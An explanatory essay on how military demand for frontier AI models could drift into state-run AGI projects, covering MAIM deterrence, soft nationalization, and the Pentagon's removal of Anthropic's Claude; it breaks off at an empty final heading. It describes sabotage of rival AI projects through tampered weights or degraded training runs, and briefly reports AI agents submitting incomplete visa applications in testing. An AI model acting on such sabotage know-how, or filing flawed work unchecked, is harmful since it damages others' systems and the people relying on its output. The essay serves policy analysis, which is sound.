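# Military demand for frontier AI models and the path to state-run AGI projects

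## The argument and its background

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. It can write text and software, analyse documents and carry out multi-step tasks. The companies that develop these models, called frontier labs, sell access to the public and businesses, and now also to armed forces. In May 2026 the US defence department (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) announced that it would run commercial AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight suppliers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

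Classified information is legally restricted to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. The three main US classification levels are confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The new agreements cover networks that the Pentagon labels Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 6 networks store and process material up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026).

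A commercial model can move onto a secret network because a trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on suitable computers, with or without a connection to the developer. A copy on a secret network can therefore come to differ from the version sold to the public, and outsiders may never learn how.

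*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as explicitly trying to build AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks, which is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. (Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI.) So when the Pentagon buys from OpenAI or Google, it buys from a company that is also trying to build AGI. The stage beyond AGI is superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

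### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI labs. They compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, no nuclear power strikes first, because the victim could still destroy the attacker. In their view, a similar form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), keeps any power from racing to build superintelligence, because its rivals would wreck the project before it could finish.

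The trigger is an aggressive bid by one state for dominance through AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals have two reasons to fear such a bid. If the project succeeds and its makers keep control of it, they gain a lead that could turn into lasting superiority over every other state. If they lose control of it, everyone is in danger. A rival therefore has grounds to interfere whichever outcome is more likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about a state reaching superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and build their own successors. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, leaving other states little time to respond.

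Their ladder of responses starts with espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and where. Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders might tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than intended, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. A state that found this too slow could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is physical strikes on data centres, and the last is wider hostilities unrelated to AI facilities.

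Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. They also think states must work to maintain the regime. States should agree on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a war, and should build large data centres far from cities. To tell destabilising AI projects from acceptable use, they should use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that governments need not rely on spies alone when deciding whether to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military deployments. Such openness would spare data centres that only run AI services for consumers.

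States need to recognise a bid early because MAIM differs from its nuclear model in when they must act. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, because a state that already had superintelligence might be beyond punishment. Rivals must therefore judge an unfinished project from whatever signs reach them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the idea, that states would probably threaten projects "they perceived as imminent threats to their survival". On that wording, whether a project becomes a target depends on what its rivals believe about it rather than on its real purpose.

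Critics have repeatedly attacked this point. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the regime lacks clear or monitorable red lines. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that states would struggle to identify who had sabotaged them and could not be sure of being able to retaliate. The central objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is that states would have difficulty seeing into a rival's programme. Barnett and Scher write that security at the main AGI projects has to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch the projects and break into them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

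A state with poor visibility may miss a real bid for superintelligence or see one where none exists. The worry about military adoption concerns false alarms.

### What the same paper recommends for armed forces

The three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means strengthening a state through AI without making a bid for superintelligence. For competitiveness, the paper recommends making AI chips at home, as insurance against a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. It also recommends legal rules for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf with little supervision, a secure supply of drones for the armed forces, and the use of AI in command and control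 and in offensive cyber operations.

The paper does not treat this advice as a threat to deterrence. Under its scheme, a state can use AI throughout its armed forces and still refrain from a race to superintelligence, just as a nuclear power can modernise its army without seeking a first-strike capability. This position is coherent as long as outsiders can distinguish military adoption of AI from a race to superintelligence.

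Hendrycks and his co-authors are much less enthusiastic about a Manhattan Project for AGI, a crash programme directed by the government and modelled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had called for one in 2024. Hendrycks and his co-authors object that the plan assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a catastrophe, without acting to prevent it. They expect rivals to take hostile countermeasures, so a programme meant to make the United States safe would provoke the attacks the country feared.

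The paper recommends military adoption and warns against a state-run rush to build AGI, and both recommendations concern the same few companies. In 2026 the lab that supplies a military command also trains the next frontier model, perhaps with the same engineers and in the same data centres. The paper's clearest example of acceptable use, a data centre that runs consumer services, does not help much with a model on a secret network, because no consumer uses that model and foreign inspectors are unlikely to get access to it.

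Washington and Beijing can interpret the same cyber operation differently. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports in June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. For Washington, this is the kind of AI use that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends. Officials in Beijing could reasonably see a leading AGI developer helping American intelligence break into their systems, and perhaps into the data centres of Chinese labs.

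### The argument in numbered premises

The following argument has five steps, the last of which is the conclusion. Writers on AI policy tend to defend parts of it separately.

1. Armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
2. Dependence brings secrecy and security clearances, and these spread from the use of models to their development.
3. Control over development then passes to the state.
4. Rivals cannot tell the result from a bid for superintelligence.
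5. So ordinary military adoption can set off the reaction that deterrence reserves for such a bid.

The argument is that a race could start without anyone intending it. Officers want good tools, security officials want to protect secrets, the lab wants the contract, and a foreign intelligence service prefers to assume the worst. This makes the argument more troubling than the familiar warning about a deliberate Manhattan Project, because a government could heed that warning by not starting one.

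A long argument is easy to overrate because each step sounds plausible once the reader has granted the one before. If each of the first four premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the truth of those before it, all four together would have a chance of about 24 per cent (0.7⁴). These figures are only an illustration, and the later steps depend less strictly on the earlier ones than the multiplication implies. A rival, judging from outside, could mistake a lab for an arm of the state while the lab's managers still made every decision, and the danger would then arise without any transfer of control. A government could also take over AI development for reasons that have little to do with its armed forces.

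### Evidence that would bear on each premise

An armed force that uses a model heavily depends on it, or on its supplier, only if losing either would seriously harm its operations. The best evidence of dependence is therefore a case where a force did lose one, as the Pentagon did when it cut off Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, put the transition at about 90 per cent complete on September 10. Michael also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". The speed and cost of the switch are evidence about dependence on a single company. They are much weaker evidence about dependence on frontier models as a class, because the Pentagon replaced one such model with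 others. Assessing that broader dependence would require knowing what units could still do with no frontier model at all. The depth of everyday use also matters, and it varies. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents.

Secrecy affects research far more when it covers the making of new models than when it covers the running of finished ones. A clearance for the engineer who installs a model on a secret network has little effect on research. Clearances for the people who design training runs would have a large effect, as would training on classified data or a ban on publishing methods. Customer requests are also useful evidence, since they can affect how a lab builds its models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle,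 2026) draws on records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit to report that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines an instruction. A lab could meet such a request by making a separate military version or by changing how it trains all its models, and these options have very different consequences for the rest of its work. Contract records can help show which is happening, such as those behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which concern OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The rules for access to classified networks can help too. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that Michael ordered a study of those rules in an October memorandum, including what facilities suppliers need and how they access customer data.

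Ownership is a poor test of control. The Cairo Review suggests looking instead at who has custody of the models, who has access to them, who has authority over their release and who has the final say when the government and the lab disagree. Statutes and contracts show what a government may demand of a lab, but public disputes between them are more informative because they show who gave way. The Cairo Review counts military dependence as one of four developments that could push Washington towards control. The others are a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. A government takeover after a cyber disaster would therefore show that states can absorb labs, but not that military demand leads them to do so.

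Whether rivals can tell a merged project from a superintelligence bid depends partly on physical signs. A competent intelligence service might be able to distinguish the two if they differ in data centre size, electricity use, hiring or pattern of computing, but probably not if they differ only in what the managers intend. Evidence about beliefs is just as relevant, because a state might have all the information it needed and still distrust it. This evidence includes official doctrine, what Chinese and American analysts write about each other's labs, and how each government has interpreted ambiguous military programmes in the past.

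The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the numbered list, which is that states would respond to a bid for superintelligence with sabotage. Wildeford finds it unclear whether Hendrycks and his co-authors are predicting this response or recommending it, and doubts the prediction. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and two conclusions and reviews the grounds for doubting each claim. If the doubters are right, a false alarm might lead to nothing worse than more spying or a faster rival programme. The rungs of the ladder also require different degrees of confidence. A government would want to be very sure before it bombed a data centre, but it might try to corrupt a training run on little more than a suspicion, particularly if it expected to go undetected.

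## What counts as a state-run AGI project

Nobody can judge whether control over AI development has passed to the state without first settling what that control consists of. The usual choice between a private company and a nationalized one turns on ownership alone, which is a poor guide to control. Six separate questions give a better picture:

1. Who owns the company?
2. Who pays for the work?
3. Who sets the research agenda, meaning which models the lab trains and for what purpose?
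4. Who holds the weights, and who can keep others from getting them?
5. Who decides on release, including when a model goes out and to whom?
6. Who may know what is going on inside?

A state can control some parts of a lab's work and not others. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide in response. It was still a private company that chose its own research, but for a time officials had decided who could use its products.

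In China, a standing rule similarly lets the state keep an AI product off the domestic market without owning the company behind it. According to Lawfare, a site that covers national security law, every public-facing AI service must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. More than 700 generative models had completed that filing by the end of 2025.

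### Agenda, weights and release

A state-run AGI project is an effort to build AGI in which a government has the final say over the research agenda, the model weights and release. The test for each is whether officials prevail when they disagree with the lab's managers.

The definition requires all three powers because governments already hold one of them in familiar arrangements that few people would call state-run. Drug regulators decide which medicines reach patients, but companies choose what to develop. A ministry that commissions software sets the goal, but the supplier may still keep the code and sell it elsewhere. A government with a copy of a model on its own network can run it but has no say over what the lab trains next. A government with all three powers can direct the work, keep the result to itself and decide when anyone else gets it, and it would want the same powers in an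 attempt to build superintelligence.

Control of the agenda has to include the power to direct research as well as to block it. Officials who can only approve or reject large training runs cannot make a lab build what they want. The agenda also concerns goals more than methods. A government that orders a lab to automate AI research within two years has set the agenda, even if engineers decide how to design the models. For control of the weights, the power to exclude others matters more than possession, because weights are files that can exist in many places at once.

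A state can run an AGI project without owning the company, because contracts, laws and emergency orders could transfer all three powers while the shareholders kept their shares. Ownership also does not guarantee control. Some governments own companies outright but let commercial managers run them, and a minority shareholder may have almost no influence. Ownership still matters because a majority owner can replace the board and then take the other powers.

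Money and secrecy are also poor tests. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) treats the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as the two leading examples of a state racing towards a technology, each of which took about 0.4 per cent of US economic output at its peak. The government ran both, but it kept the Manhattan Project secret and broadcast the moon landing on television. Private companies also routinely keep research secret from their own governments.

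### Soft nationalization

Most arrangements between a private lab and a state-run project are forms of what AI governance researchers Cheng and Katzke called soft nationalization in August 2024. They define it as a wide range of policy levers that a government can use to increase its control over the direction, impact and applications of a private industry, perhaps without ever taking full ownership. Under total nationalization, the government takes both ownership and control. Cheng and Katzke offer soft nationalization as a forecast of American behaviour and do not recommend any of the levers.

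Cheng and Katzke expect the softer version for practical reasons. Microsoft, Google and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion and have built their AI labs into the rest of their business, so a takeover would be expensive and would face fierce resistance in the courts and in Congress. American politicians would also worry that a takeover would slow the research they were trying to secure. Cheng and Katzke think some combination of levers could meet the government's security needs at a much lower cost.

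Their list has thirteen groups of levers. Sorted by the six questions, the main ones are these:

- Ownership: minority stakes of perhaps 10 to 25 per cent; "golden shares" that carry a veto over major decisions; majority ownership, as with General Motors in 2009; and a full buyout, as with the railway company Conrail in 1976.
- Payment: government contracts, joint research programmes, windfall taxes and caps on investors' returns.
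- Agenda: seats on the board, government appointment of executives, partnerships to build military models, prior approval of large training runs, bans on some research, central allocation of computing power, and the merger of AI teams into a federal agency.
- Weights: compulsory cybersecurity and physical security, government ownership of intellectual property, and public ownership of the main computing clusters.
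- Release: licences for particular uses, lists of permitted or forbidden customers, and a federal agency as the sole distributor of advanced AI.
- Knowledge: reports on training runs, permanent government liaisons inside the labs, security clearances for key researchers, limits on their travel, and classification of research.

The agenda entry groups together levers that give a government very different degrees of control. Prior approval and research bans only let officials block work. A single board seat gives them a vote, but the other directors can outvote them. Appointing the executives, allocating the computing power or absorbing the team would let officials decide what to build. A government could use levers under every other heading and still not run the project.

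One of Cheng and Katzke's hypothetical scenarios comes close to a state-run project. In late 2029, American intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones. The US government makes the labs devote substantial resources to military AI, requires clearances for key researchers, puts its own representatives on the labs' boards and introduces permits for advanced chips. It gains considerable control over the labs' agenda, but the labs keep their model weights and still mostly decide what to release. The only scenario in which the government buys a company outright is set in 2035 and involves a biotech startup whose AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses. A government could buy and absorb a startup far more easily than Google's AI business.

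The term is too broad, covering everything from an ordinary contract to a buyout. Many industries have inspectors and licences but are not considered nationalized. Cheng and Katzke accept that many of the levers, especially monitoring and oversight, do not amount to nationalization on their own. The number of levers in use is therefore a poor measure of state control, because ten new reporting rules would give officials a lot of information about a lab without changing its agenda.

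### Stages of escalation

Cheng and Katzke list measures that a government can choose from according to circumstances. In a summer 2026 essay on nationalization for The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo arranges similar measures in a sequence.

In Triolo's first stage, visibility, the government learns what the labs are doing through reports, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters and security requirements. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain access to frontier training runs and a say over some deployments, and they restrict who may use certain models and whether a lab may publish the weights. The third, operational integration, involves classified development streams, dependence on defence contracts, secure facilities for selected models and government direction of computing capacity. Triolo expects outright seizure to become a serious option only if these measures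 fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

Triolo writes that formal nationalization is not close in the United States, but that soft nationalization is "already underway". An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models and created a voluntary 30-day channel for labs to show the government a model before release. He describes the result as "state access without formal state control". He also lists events that could move Washington closer to operational integration, which implies that he does not think it has got there. He thinks the most likely outcome resembles the defence industry, where companies stay private but accept clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

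The stages are useful, but not as a timetable, because parts of operational integration have arrived before parts of visibility. The Pentagon signed its agreements for classified networks in May 2026, and Triolo himself notes that Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations. Mandatory incident reporting, which is part of the visibility stage, was still under consideration in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

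Conditional permission has advanced furthest on model release. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the Trump administration. The government got its way both times, but through a one-off directive and behind-the-scenes pressure, without a standing power over release. The restriction on Anthropic was also temporary. Triolo thinks that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision together, and he expects the confusion to lead to demands for clearer government authority.

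On his scale, a lab could become state-run during operational integration, before any seizure. Once officials direct a secret development stream and allocate its computing power, they control most of the agenda. If the stream runs in a government facility, they probably also hold the model weights and decide on release. Seizure would then change little besides formal ownership.

Triolo uses a different term for China, "state steering", because Beijing can already shape what companies do through procurement, the allocation of computing power, model registration and party channels. Beijing has less need to seize a lab than Washington might have, and more reason to hesitate, since a takeover could drive away the researchers who make the lab valuable. He concludes that China may be further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume but closer than the United States to state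 control in practice.

### Five hard cases

Contractors did much of the work on the Manhattan Project, which the US Army directed from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, subsidiaries of Union Carbide and Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The companies remained shareholder-owned throughout, but the government chose the goal, owned the plants and the fissile material, and decided whether to use the bombs. Most workers knew only what their own task required. An AGI project organised this way would easily meet the definition.

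From outside, an AGI project of this type might look quite different from the Manhattan Project, which gathered top scientists at a remote site. Levin and Maas argue that a state could secretly support private companies and spread the computing over many locations. They see massive funding and strategic urgency as the essential similarities. Funding has become a weaker sign since they wrote. They put the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak budget at about $80 billion a year and considered an effort on that scale beyond the private sector. In 2020, no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. Four years later, Cheng and Katzke put private funding in the frontier AI industry at more than $1 trillion.

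The US Energy Department owns Los Alamos and pays for most of its work, while a contractor employs the scientists and manages daily operations. If the department asked such a contractor to build AGI, kept the weights on its own machines and decided who could use them, the project would be state-run even though none of the scientists worked for the state. Contractors have real freedom over methods, and a laboratory director can persuade officials to take on a project they had not considered. The project is still state-run as long as the officials can refuse and order something else.

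By contrast, the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, without a seat on the board. *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang, 2026) discusses reports of talks about similar stakes in OpenAI and other labs, and these reports have made the Intel deal look like a possible model for AI. As a shareholder, the government profits if Intel does well, but it cannot order the company to design a particular chip. The government can put pressure on Intel through subsidies and export rules, as it could before it held any shares.

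A lab is a supplier if all it does for the military is sell a classified copy, meaning a version of its model that runs on a secret network. Fried (2026), writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Anthropic, which in July 2025 became the first frontier lab with permission to deploy its models on classified US networks. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. The dispute was over what officers could do with a finished model, and winning it would not have given the Pentagon control over what Anthropic trained next or released to the public. Anthropic would have been more than a supplier if the Pentagon had gained the right to commission its next model and keep it off the market.

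The Super Intelligence Force has the most misleading name of the five, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems far below human ability. MeriTalk reports that Trump told the executive branch to use the term in official documents. He created the Force on October 4, 2026, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, among the Force's members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to submit recommendations.

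The Force coordinates policy and does not build models. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) says it will not function as a research laboratory. At the outset, Trump had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. So far it has mostly sought information and promises. Clayton raised the idea of mandatory incident reports after news that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. On December 3, members of the Force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance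 by January 31, 2027. None of these commitments gives officials a say over what a lab trains. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force is a separate unit that protects American AI from foreign agents and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The five cases answer the six questions as follows:

| Question | Manhattan Project | Government laboratory under a contractor | Intel after the 2025 stake | Lab that sells a classified copy | Super Intelligence Force |
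|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Government owns the plants; contractors stay private | Government owns the site; contractor employs the staff | Mostly private shareholders; government about 10% | Private shareholders | Government body |
| Who pays? | Government | Government | Customers, investors and some public funds | Investors and customers, including the military | Government |
| Who sets the agenda? | Army | Government sets goals; contractor proposes methods | Company | Lab | No research agenda |
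| Who holds the weights, or their equivalent? | Government (fissile material and bomb designs) | Government | Company (chip designs) | Lab, with one copy on a secret network | No weights |
| Who decides on release? | President | Government | Company | Lab for the public version; military for access to its copy | Can recommend rules only |
| Who may know? | Cleared staff, each for their own task | Cleared staff, where the work is secret | Company, apart from normal disclosure | Lab knows the model; military knows how it uses the copy | Officials, who want more reports from labs |
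| State-run AGI project? | Yes in form, but for a bomb | Yes, if its goal is AGI | No | No | No |

A single unit of a company might also count as a state-run AGI project, even if the company as a whole does not. Cheng and Katzke cite Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, a secretive unit that designs military aircraft inside a much larger business, as a precedent for partnerships to build AI for the government. A lab could set up a similar unit, let officials direct it and go on selling chatbots to the public. Keeping the unit's work separate from the lab's public products would be harder than in aircraft design, because both would probably start from the same base model. If officials set a deadline for the unit, they might also determine how quickly the lab develops its next public model.

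## How far armed forces and AI companies depend on each other

A lab that only sells the Pentagon a classified copy of its model keeps control of its own research. That arrangement may not last if the Pentagon comes to depend on the model so heavily that it can neither accept the lab's terms nor risk losing access.

An armed force uses a model when its staff work with it but could easily return to their old methods. It relies on the model once it has built software, procedures and training around it. Removing the model would then take months, but operations could continue in the meantime. The force depends on the model only when losing it or its supplier would seriously harm operations.

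A force relies on a model, rather than just using it, if losing the model would disrupt its work. It depends on the model if replacing it would take longer than the force can manage without it. If a new model takes six months to install and analysts can cope with older tools for a year, the force relies on the current model but does not depend on it. If analysts would start missing threats within a week, the force depends on it. A second model already running on the same network can cut the replacement time to days. A signed contract with a second supplier shortens it much less if that supplier's model is not yet installed.

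### Contracts and deployments

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) described their purpose as developing AI workflows for key national security missions. Biddle's fuller account draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

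Under the contracts, the Pentagon could also give the labs test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on the technology's direction, take part in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their upcoming models. Taking this much advice from the labs may lead the Pentagon to see its own needs as they do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

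An amendment of February 27, 2026, put OpenAI's engineers to work with the armed forces, including the combatant commands that run operations. A command that needs those engineers to keep its tools working depends on the company as well as the model. Biddle also reports that, according to both the Pentagon and OpenAI, the papers containing the Pentagon's request for a model that seldom refuses were drafts released by mistake, and the final contract has no such provision.

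GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025, offers commercial AI to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, mainly for office work. It passed one million users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). In May, Emil Michael said that 1.5 million people across the department were using AI, up from about 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). By July, the portal had 1.7 million users (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September, a senior official gave the same total since the portal's launch and estimated that 500,000 people used generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, another official's figure was reported as more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil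 saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two officials were probably counting different things, or the first was repeating July's total.

These figures measure use, some of which is compulsory. One official told Vincent about an order requiring staff to run every product through AI at least once before review. The daily users may well have come to rely on the portal, and its 100,000 custom AI agents would need rebuilding or retesting if the underlying model changed. But much of this work may not need a frontier model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that the department lacks the computing capacity to put AI into everything and should choose models of the right size for each job.

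### The "AI-first" memorandum

Some of this growth follows from an order by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. On January 9, 2026, he issued the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a six-page memorandum in which he directs the whole department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. The strategy sets up seven flagship projects. One develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, and another aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. A third, GenAI.mil, aims to reach staff at every classification level.

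Hegseth tied future funding for AI tools mainly to how much people use them and how much they help missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from AI systems that do not behave as their users intend.

His instructions on suppliers would make the Pentagon less dependent on any one lab and more dependent on frontier labs as a group. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Only companies near the frontier have much to offer under that rule. He also told programme managers to build systems from modules, so that they could replace components "at commercial velocity", and to document the connections between modules well enough for another company to plug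 in its product without the main contractor's help.

Hegseth issued the memorandum seven weeks before he cut off Anthropic, so it was already Pentagon policy that AI suppliers should be replaceable, but the department was far from achieving this. In February 2026, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It was available there through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company. Even for the unclassified portal, the Pentagon announced a partnership in February to add ChatGPT but did not announce the model's arrival until August.

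Michael was already trying to widen the military's choice of models. At a White House meeting in February, he told technology executives that the military wanted their models at all classification levels, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. At the end of that month, OpenAI agreed to a classified deployment. The eight agreements for classified networks followed in May.

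Only some of the Pentagon's eight suppliers could replace Claude. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026, develop closed frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are valuable here mainly for their cloud computing. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that the other two, NVIDIA and Reflection, are new to classified work. Both make open models, whose weights a customer can download and keep. Open models best protect the Pentagon against a supplier that changes its mind, because no company can take back weights the Pentagon already holds. But an open model that falls behind the frontier would not meet Hegseth's demand for the latest technology.

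### War with Iran and the removal of Claude

On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Claude was by then part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which organises intelligence and other military data. Analysts use Maven to look through material such as satellite images and drone footage. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which summarises reporting by the BBC, says that the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Capital Brief reports that, according to sources who spoke to The Washington Post, Claude remained a key part of the Iran campaign despite the ban.

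Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. Claude sat on top of existing software, had no connection to weapons, and did not choose targets by itself. Losing it would have slowed analysts down, and they might have missed targets or checked them less carefully, but aircraft and missiles would still have worked.

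The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's AI about eight months after declaring the company a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In mid-March, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported. By mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, according to Fortune (2026), but it missed the August deadline and then Michael's target of the end of September.

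Accounts conflict on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Michael told Vincent in September that Maven had switched to other models months earlier and that its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the week before it announced that it had stopped, including for intelligence work and operations against Iran. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, which carries the BBC report, also quotes Kahn's view that the delay shows such models are not "plug and play". Michael had an obvious interest in making the change look easy. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials who may have seen only some offices, and other parts of the Pentagon could have kept using Claude after Maven stopped.

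One of those sources said that Pentagon staff used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute, including its Mythos models, which came out after Hegseth's order. If so, parts of the department were adopting new products from a supplier they were supposed to be removing. June reports also suggest this, saying that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos against Chinese networks. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, Anthropic had offered in the February negotiations to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under foreign surveillance law. In return it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not analyse commercial data on Americans, and the Pentagon refused. ExecutiveGov reports that the House intelligence committee has approved a bill that, if enacted, would significantly increase funding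 for intelligence agencies' access to frontier AI.

The eight-month removal is strong evidence of reliance, and the Pentagon arguably depended on Claude for a few months. In March it was using the model in a war and could not begin the switch for more than a month. Its leaders kept using a product they had publicly called a security risk, which suggests that they feared going without it more. But Anthropic did not withdraw Claude, so nobody saw how the Pentagon would have managed without it. An overnight withdrawal by an angry supplier would have been a much harsher test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that troops should not lose important tools during major combat, according to Fortune (2026).

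### What government business is worth to the labs

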